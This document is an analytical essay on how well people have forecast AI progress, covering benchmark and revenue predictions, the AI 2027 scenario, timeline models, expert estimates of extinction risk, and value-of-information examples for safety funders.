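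Cybench was the one benchmark that forecasters clearly got wrong. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of them and found two likely causes. Some hadn't extended the existing trend and just thought the tasks sounded hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts unwelcome attention.

The median revenue forecast was further off, at $16 billion compared with an actual $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey itself, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that included OpenAI's revenue for August 2024 instead of December. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $21.8 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains about 40% of the gap. The rest is because respondents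 didn't expect revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

The survey's questions about dangerous abilities used the risk levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a 2023 document on how the company tracks severe risks from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity from low to medium, 65% that it would do the same for model autonomy, and 30% that it would raise chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three ratings and dropped a fourth category, persuasion. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to each question.

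Respondents justified the 30% by arguing that models would struggle to invent truly new biological threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also get the high rating by giving meaningful help to someone with only basic training in biology. The reasoning failed here, because few respondents expected models to do that by the end of 2025.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected them later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Three AI Futures Project staff, whose views on AI are among the most dramatic, finished 10th, 16th and 41st of 413, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That list includes only staff who agreed to be named, so it may overstate how well the staff did overall. Still, as in the 2022 tournament, accuracy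 over a year or so doesn't show whose longer-term expectations are right.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The story includes dates and numbers, so it can be checked against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project estimated how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. Its overall estimate was about 0.65.

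That number depends on how they combined the predictions. They first averaged within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across the categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean rises to 0.75 and the median to 0.84, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power and most of those were on pace. Their preferred method is reasonable, since the seven forecasts about computing power shouldn't dominate the result.

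The individual results vary widely. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, so the project did much better on revenue than the survey respondents did. For METR's time horizon at 80% success, the pace was 0.66 using the curve the project originally published, which contained an error, and 1.04 using the curve its model should have produced.

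The project judged most of its descriptive predictions to be on pace, but this was a self-assessment, and it concedes that at least one prediction was already true when it was published. It also underestimated how close the race would be. In the story, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the project now puts the real lead at two months or less.

The *AI 2027* project calculated in early 2026 that if progress continued at about 65% of the predicted pace, and computing power and staff grew more slowly, the scenario's progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had shortened only slightly and that they felt "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later, METR found that AI had sped up Anthropic's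 progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR is right, the speedup from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They called this very unexpected and moved their forecasts for automated AI research earlier, to 2027.

A scenario can be behind on benchmarks and valuations but ahead on AI's contribution to research, so the November calculation doesn't contradict the earlier grade. But the calculation rests on an estimate for a single company, and METR would not be surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the evidence. He finds that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could do at 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the November revision but complains that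 people who made such large changes after one report should have made many of them months earlier. The size of the revision matters to funders because it shows that forecasters who study the subject full-time changed their minds substantially within one grant cycle.

### Forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed.

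A reader's comment below the post points out that the test had only 15 programming problems, so reaching a 2030 forecast this early makes the experts' error look larger than it was. GPT-5.2 solved five problems, about three more than the two or so implied by the experts' 14% forecast. Earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast what METR's time horizon at 80% success would be at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

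The experts' figure implies a doubling about every seven months, close to the average since 2019. If they had used METR's faster rate since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, they would have forecast 5.8 hours. They seem to have expected progress to return to its earlier pace.

A longer-range question from the same panel may also have been settled early. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, by 2040. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly. Mowshowitz reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis, and that Anthropic has since shortened the computer-checkable proof to 76,000 lines. If mathematicians confirm the proof, the event happened very soon after the forecast, though the experts thought it unlikely in any given year.

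Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Looking back at 2025, she had been somewhat too optimistic about most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, at about $17 billion. For the end of 2026 she predicted:

| Quantity | Latest value in January | Median forecast | 20th to 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
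| METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 h 49 min | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | not given |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5bn | $110bn | $60bn to $300bn |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1% to 7% |

Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called her software forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She knew the 12-hour estimate was noisy, so she also considered that the model had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that would take people more than eight hours.

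METR's November figure of about 40 hours, a working week, is at the top of her January range. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models at that level, came out in early September. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours. So her January median was too low, and her revised guess is close to the trend but perhaps a little high. The year's final figures for revenue and public concern are not yet available.

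One forecast for 2026 has done well so far. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI models with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of predicting real events. The best model had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better), and models were improving by about 0.016 a year. In *How well can large language models predict the future*, the institute extrapolated this trend and expected models to match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. By July 2026 the institute judged that models had "likely reached parity".

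However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and estimated how they would have done since. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the result in *Not So Fast* and notes that professional human forecasters still comfortably beat AI models in quarterly contests on the forecasting site Metaculus. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the objection that the human data is old is sound.

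### Which way the errors went

General forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters guessed too low in Steinhardt's contest and in the 2022 tournament, and experts did the same in the tournament and on the panel's programming question. People deeply involved in AI safety came closer on benchmarks but sometimes guessed too high, as both the survey respondents and *AI 2027* did on SWE-bench Verified.

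Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds a similar order over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. Todd includes his own forecasts among those that were too slow, even though he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility.

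Forecasts of what people and institutions will do have a more mixed record. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual industry review, has graded 69 of its one-year predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. If partial hits count as half, the first 59 predictions score 75% for company behaviour and products, 63% for research, and 38% for both investment and geopolitics, though the last two categories contain only four predictions each. Many of the misses were right about the direction of events but wrong about the timing. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, but this took until about 2022.

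### Which errors cost a funder most

A laboratory that designed a hacking test in early 2025 using the survey's forecast for Cybench would have expected models to fail 38% of such tasks at the end of the year, but they failed only 18%. The test would have run out of hard tasks sooner than planned, and the laboratory would have had to write more. That would have taken money and some months of work, but most of what it had built would still have been useful.

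Funders who misjudge AI's effects on society can spend money on the wrong problem. A funder who thought in early 2025 that models probably wouldn't help beginners with biological weapons that year might have put off paying for safeguards. A two-year project started after OpenAI raised its rating would deliver them in 2027 or later. Someone might have planned a public campaign around the forecast that 2% of Americans would name technology as the top problem, but the actual share was less than a third of that. Revenue matters less directly, but it pays for the next generation of models, so a funder who underestimates it will probably also underestimate how fast companies can expand.

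These errors therefore tend to matter more than errors on benchmarks, though there is only weak evidence that people are worse at forecasting social effects. In the AI Digest survey, forecasters' ranges contained the outcome slightly more often for public concern than for the Cybench benchmark. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from, and it recommends collecting more, which would be fairly cheap to fund.

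### How much a few questions can prove

This evidence comes from only a few dozen questions, and many of their outcomes were correlated. When language models got better at reasoning, scores rose on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad alike, so four wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake.

A rough test using the 2022 tournament treats the superforecasters' four probabilities as the chances of results at least as good as those that occurred. If the four questions were independent, the chance of all four results would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000. If they were so closely linked that the olympiad gold guaranteed the other three results, the chance would be 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The same calculations for the experts give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12.

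The objection therefore makes the evidence much weaker than it first appears, but does not eliminate it. Even on the assumption most favourable to them, the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI in 2022. The evidence that the experts were also too pessimistic is much weaker, and would be unconvincing if it came from the tournament alone. Steinhardt's contest and the panel's 2026 questions, which involved different questions and mostly different people, also suggest that forecasters were too pessimistic.

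Apart from the State of AI Report's, these records all come from 2021 to 2026, when AI improved unusually fast, and more questions of this kind cannot fix that. Forecasters who expect a return to the slower historical pace will look bad throughout such a period, even if their expectation was reasonable. The same habit would have served them well on hydrogen and carbon capture. A funder who corrects for past errors by moving every AI forecast to an earlier date is assuming that the fast period will continue, and if it ends in 2027, the corrected forecasts will be the wrong ones.

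## Can anyone date human-level AI or estimate its danger?

So far, people who forecast human-level AI have had feedback only when a date they named went by and nothing had happened.

### Predictions since the 1950s

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the prediction. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Others in the field were more cautious. According to AI Impacts, fewer than a third of participants in a 1972 survey by the British researcher Donald Michie expected human-level AI by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest expected it later.

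Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in such predictions. From a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, they selected the 95 that dated human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the year the predictor had given a 50% chance, or the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The predictions often differed by fifty years. About a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the time of writing, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. The data did not support the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of the 55 predictions tested fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

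Armstrong and Sotala's paper is best known for concluding that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this conclusion came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. The column they used to identify experts recorded how each person had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, among others, were counted as both experts and non-experts.

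Armstrong then sorted the predictions by profession. Researchers who worked specifically on general AI put its arrival 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that either group was accurate. Experts still disagreed so widely that many of them must be badly wrong, whenever human-level AI arrives.

### What the current dates refer to

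The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, which has run them since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest, from December 2024. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. The sample probably contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.

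In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it existed. Halving that 80% puts the experts' view closer to a 40% chance by 2050 than to an even chance.

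In late July 2026, forecasters on the site Metaculus predicted that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. To count, a single system must pass a long conversation test against expert judges, do well on exam and programming questions, and assemble a model car from instructions. The forecast for "weakly general" AI, which has easier requirements, was August 2028.

The AI Futures Project forecasts a narrower milestone that it calls the automated coder, which is AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

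| Forecast | What has to happen | Date given in 2022 or 2023 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2059 (2022) | 2042 (December 2024) |
| AI Impacts, occupations | Machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2164 (2022) | 2098 (December 2024) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats top professionals in mainly non-physical work, assuming it does so before 2100 | none | 2050 (spring 2026) |
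| Metaculus | One system passes four tests, including building a model car | early 2030s (late 2023) | October 2032 (July 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Transformative AI in 2023, an automated coder in 2026 | 2027 (2023) | mid-2028 (early 2026) |

The researchers' date hardly changed at first, moving from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022). Over the next two and a half years it moved 17 years earlier, most likely because of ChatGPT. Kokotajlo's date moved later and then back. In 2023, he, Ajeya Cotra and the economist Ege Erdil compared their medians for transformative AI, which were 2027, 2036 and 2073 respectively, according to *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*. Their medians were up to 46 years apart even though they had heard one another's arguments.

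Two of these dates fit the pattern that Armstrong and Sotala found in older predictions. The researchers' date was about 18 years away in December 2024, and the panel's was 24 years away in 2026. This doesn't prove either date wrong, but Metaculus forecasters and the AI Futures Project expect their milestones much sooner.

People who publish bold short-term predictions have tended to be too early. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor graded a collection of public forecasts about 2025 and found that most had overestimated progress, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Taylor points out that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect dramatic progress, so the collection doesn't represent forecasters in general.

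### How the wording changes the answer

AI Impacts asks some people when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every job. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the 2024 survey, it was 56 years later. AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, so differences between the two groups can't explain such a large gap. AI Impacts does not know the full reason for it.

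The question format makes a smaller difference. Respondents' answers have generally implied later dates when the survey gives a year and asks for a probability than when it gives a probability and asks for a year. AI Impacts combines the answers to both formats, so its published date depends partly on how many people get each one.

The same people can also give very different answers about closely related events. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, AI would fully replace human labour cheaply or change society just as much.

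Survey organisers can misread the answers too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how their fellow panellists would later judge AI's progress, but reported the results as the probability of the progress itself. It revised its report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after critics objected.

A median also hides disagreement among people who answered the same question. The top quarter of the panel's experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while the bottom quarter gave at most 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

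### How a timeline model produces a date

Forecasters can estimate the steps that lead to human-level AI instead of guessing its date directly. The AI Futures Project's model starts with projections of a leading company's computing power and number of researchers each year. It combines computing power with software efficiency into a quantity called effective compute. If better software lets the company train an equally able AI model with half the computing power, the company's effective compute on the same chips has doubled.

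The project then has to link effective compute to coding ability. The original version did this by measuring how METR's time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, grew with effective compute. The forecaster also has to decide how long a time horizon an automated coder needs, which nobody knows because METR's self-contained tasks differ from the work of a software company.

The model's last step accounts for feedback. As AI does more of the coding, software improves faster, which raises effective compute and makes the automated coder arrive sooner. The project runs the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the resulting spread of dates is its forecast.

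A much simpler calculation shows how much the answer depends on two of the guesses. It assumes that the horizon was 40 hours in early September 2026 and that the next doubling takes 3.6 months, METR's latest figure. The third column of the table keeps every doubling at 3.6 months, and the fourth makes each doubling 10% shorter than the one before.

| Horizon an automated coder needs | Doublings from 40 hours | Every doubling takes 3.6 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
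|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | January 2028 |
| 10 working years | 9.0 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 100 working years | 12.3 | May 2030 | November 2028 |

If the horizon doubles at a steady pace, requiring a horizon a hundred times as long delays the automated coder by two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only ten months. At that shrinking rate, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite in September 2029.

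In June 2025 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, criticized a curve of this kind in the earlier model behind *AI 2027*. One objection was that the starting point hardly changes the date such a curve predicts. In the example above, if the best models had a horizon of 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, they would reach one working year only nine months later. Other objections were that the curve had little evidence behind it, that it fitted past data badly, and that parts of the code did not match the written description.

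Eli Lifland, a co-author, acknowledged and corrected some errors but defended the idea that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. He argued that an AI that can do every task a person can do, however long, has an infinite horizon by definition, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than steady doubling. He and his co-authors also expect that moving from one-year tasks to two-year tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks.

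This is a good argument that the curve bends upwards somewhere, but it doesn't show that the bend comes before the automated coder or that each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. The faster doublings METR has measured since 2024 could reflect a bend or a single jump from reasoning models.

The choice of model had a large effect. The authors' rough median for a superhuman coder was 2028 in April 2025, while Lifland's settings in the rebuilt model at the end of that year gave May 2031 for an automated coder, a similar milestone, according to Taylor. Forecasters also still have to use judgement with the model. In the comments on a forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, another forecaster placed their views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked their own numbers and found they were close to Lifland's on two milestones. They admitted, "My views aren't that stable on reflection".

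Specialists also disagree about how strong the feedback will be. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters an 8% chance, that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much AI progress as 2018 to 2024. Estimates rose to 18% for scenarios in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

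Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found a similar split when they interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff see more of the latest systems but also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

### What research on long-range forecasting adds

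In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy reviewed past forecasts of events ten or more years ahead. Most forecasters had used vague language and few had stated probabilities, so he concluded that the evidence was too thin to say how well people can forecast that far ahead.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they expected by 2000. Richard Albright assessed the list in 2002 and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with under half in other fields. Long-running trends in the cost of computing probably helped, and AI forecasters can use similar trends today.

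In a more careful test published in 2023, Tetlock and colleagues scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events over the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for border changes.

These results apply only partly to AI. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects on which change is rare. We can estimate roughly from history how often a country builds a nuclear weapon or a border moves, but there is no such rate for human-level AI. Specialists may still have an advantage in forecasting the inputs to AI, since they can track orders for chips and data centres much as nuclear specialists track enrichment plants. But even if they knew how much computing power there will be in 2030, they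 wouldn't know whether it will be enough for human-level AI.

Whether it will be enough depends partly on what Armstrong and Sotala call grind and insight. Grind is a large but familiar piece of work, and people are fairly good at predicting how long it will take. They are bad at predicting insight, which requires a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. If mathematicians confirm the recent proof by Claude and Levent Alpoge, that insight will have come fourteen years after they wrote, with help from a kind of system that did not exist then.

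Researchers disagree on whether human-level AI requires a fundamental breakthrough. The website Cybernews surveyed 103 of them in October 2026, and 52% said it does, while 19% thought current methods were enough (Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026)). The survey defined human-level AI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. 22% thought such a system already existed, and another 44% expected one within five years. Together these groups make up 66%, so at least 18% of the sample thought both that human-level AI was here or close and that it needed a breakthrough. The sample is small, but the answers show that we can infer little from a forecaster's date about what they expect to happen first.

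### Why the danger is even harder to estimate

In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median had been 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18%, and about a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more, according to Portfolio.

Experts often put the danger from AI at 10%, but they don't all mean the same outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, called 10% a reasonable estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)). According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts in a report from the MIT AI Risk Initiative also arrived at 10%, but for a far smaller disaster. Klainerman's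 *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from three people who work or have worked at AI companies, and these differ in size, deadline and conditions.

| Source of the estimate | Chance | Event | Deadline and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2024 survey (Portfolio) | 10% | Extinction or similar loss of power | None |
| Hinton (International Business Times) | 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
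| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic (Klainerman) | over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Klainerman) | about 50% | Extinction | No deadline stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (Klainerman) | 70% | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative's experts (NDTV) | 10% | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards |
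| Experts, 2022 tournament | 3% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.38% | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 |

AI models' estimates of existential risk vary much less than people's. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers the survey question. The median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, in which the 10% figure is common, so their agreement adds very little evidence.

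Some critics suspect that worried people are more likely to answer the AI Impacts surveys. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitations didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the matching medians also mean that the 5% figure probably doesn't reflect much analysis. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

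An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but forecasters have no records of other civilisations that built human-level AI. They have to start from a comparison instead, and no data can show which comparison is right. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier technologies will start with a low risk, because none has killed everyone, while one who considers what happened to other species when humans became more capable will start much higher.

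Waiting would do little to settle which forecasts of extinction are right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the observer should lower the first forecaster's chance of being right only from 50% to 47%, because the first had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Smaller disasters or near misses could provide more evidence, but people would disagree about what they meant. Accuracy on short-run questions doesn't show whose forecasts of extinction to trust either, because the 2022 tournament found almost no link between that accuracy and views on risk.

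The risk also depends on how people respond. Williams' 70% assumes no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the risk to 10%. Someone who gives a slowdown a 20% chance should put the overall risk at 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%. Someone who gives it an 80% chance should put the risk at 22%, even if the two agree about the technology. If warnings lead governments to act and no disaster follows, it will be hard to tell whether the warnings were right.

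### What a funder can use instead of a date

A wide forecast still gives useful probabilities for particular periods. Suppose a funder gives human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving before 2030, a 35% chance in the 2030s and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. Planning for the median, about 2037, would be a mistake. If doctoral students start in 2027 and graduate between 2030 and 2033, there is a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives before any of them finish, and a 40% chance that they all have at least seven years to work on safety before it arrives. The funder therefore has reason to pay for some students and also for work that will be ready by 2029.

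People with very different median forecasts can therefore support the same project. The researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. A funder who shares their view should still pay for some urgent work, though less of it than a funder who agrees with Kokotajlo.

The funder shouldn't expect the range to narrow steadily either. The AI Futures Project was asked whether another year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when the automated coder will arrive. It replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress was slower than expected. The possible dates would then spread over more years, and computing power and research staff would grow more slowly in the later ones.

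Estimates of danger can also be useful without being precise. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but both groups considered AI a priority for additional resources.

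## When would a better forecast change where the money goes?

A funder who would make the same grants whatever the forecasters concluded gains nothing from their work, however accurate it is. Decision theorists call the gain from a forecast its value of information. To calculate it, the funder finds the best choice for each piece of news that might arrive, averages the results according to how likely each piece of news is, and subtracts what the best choice would be worth with no news:

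value of information = (expected value of choosing after the news) − (expected value of the best choice without it).

If a better forecast is free and the funder interprets it correctly, its expected value can't be negative, because the funder can always ignore it. Its value is zero if no possible forecast would change the funder's choice.

### A worked example

Suppose a foundation can afford one of two projects and thinks human-level AI is equally likely to come soon or late. A quick project to build safeguards would reduce risk by 10 units if AI comes soon and 4 if it comes late. A slow training programme would reduce risk by 2 units if AI comes soon and 9 if it comes late.

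Without new information, the quick project is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 and the training programme 5.5, so the foundation funds the quick project. If it knew the date for certain, it would fund the better project for that date and get 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5 on average. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 9.5 − 7 = 2.5 units.

Suppose a forecaster is right 70% of the time and predicts "soon" and "late" equally often. After a forecast of "soon", the quick project is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. After a forecast of "late", it is worth 5.8, while the training programme is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9, so the foundation switches to the programme. The average of 8.2 and 6.9 is 7.55, a gain of 0.55.

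If the forecaster is right 60% of the time, the foundation funds the quick project whatever the forecast, because even after a forecast of "late" the quick project is worth 6.4 and the training programme 6.2. The forecast can change the choice only if the forecaster is right more than about 62% of the time.

Many funders can also support a project that works on any timeline. Suppose a third project is worth 7.5 no matter when human-level AI arrives. Without the forecast, the foundation now chooses this project. With the 70% forecast, it funds the quick project when the forecast is "soon" (8.2) and the third project when it is "late" (7.5). The average is 7.85, which is 0.35 more than without the forecast.

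| Forecast | Gain with two projects | Gain with the third project added |
|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.05 |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Always right | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The third project makes good forecasts less valuable, but it makes the weak forecast slightly useful. After a 60% forecast of "soon", the quick project is worth 7.6, slightly more than 7.5.

The foundation's existing beliefs matter too. If it already gives human-level AI an 80% chance of coming soon, a forecast of "late" from the 70% forecaster lowers that only to 63%. The training programme is better than the quick project only if the chance is below about 38%, so this forecast would not change the foundation's choice between the original two projects.

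Forecasts also cost money. If a project's value rises in proportion to its budget, a foundation with $100 million could pay up to about $7 million for the 70% forecast when it has two projects to choose from, and about $4.5 million when it has three. Waiting for the forecast adds a risk, since a quick project delayed by six months may come too late for the systems it was meant for.

The values of the projects themselves may be the hardest numbers to get right. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, MacAskill and Taylor (2026) question the argument that work counts for most if human-level AI comes soon because few other people will have worked on safety by then. One reason is that they think the future would be better by default if AI took somewhat longer to arrive. A funder who agrees should place a higher value on projects that produce results later, even if the forecast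 stays the same.

### Which projects depend on the date

Some safety work is worth more when done early, and some when done later. Ord (2014) gives several reasons in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Work done close to a technology's arrival is better aimed, because people are nearsighted about the problems of a distant technology. But early work can set a young field's course, improve researchers' skills and help the field grow. An early start also helps with problems that have what Ord calls serial depth, where each step depends on the last and extra people can't speed things up much.

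These reasons suggest a rough sorting of the projects that safety funders support.

| Project | How much the date of human-level AI matters | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing next year's models for hacking or biological skills | Little | These skills are dangerous well before AI reaches human level |
| Protecting AI companies' models from theft | Little | Current models are worth stealing, and much of the protection carries over to later ones |
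| Retraining experienced professionals | Somewhat | They can contribute within months, but a longer career adds to the benefit |
| Promoting a new law | A good deal | Legislation can take years, and an early law may cover the wrong technology |
| Supervising AI systems that do AI research | A lot (better if soon) | Companies may need methods quickly, and later systems may need different ones |
| Doctoral scholarships | A lot (better if late) | Most of the benefit comes after graduation |
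| Basic theory with many dependent steps | A lot (better if late) | More money cannot greatly shorten the work |

A project near the top of the table may still depend heavily on other forecasts, such as how good next year's models will be at hacking.

Laws are hard to time even with a good forecast. *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, by a writer who worked at OpenAI, applies the Collingridge dilemma, in which governments often act either too early, when they know too little, or too late, when the technology is harder to change. David Collingridge, who studied the control of technology, proposed acting in steps that governments can reverse, which makes the exact date less important.

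The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced models, goes further in *Enough about AI timelines*. The post accepts that a good estimate can be worth making, but argues that most updates don't matter to anyone with a strong intervention, and that an intervention is probably too fragile to be worth working on if every small change in the forecast matters.

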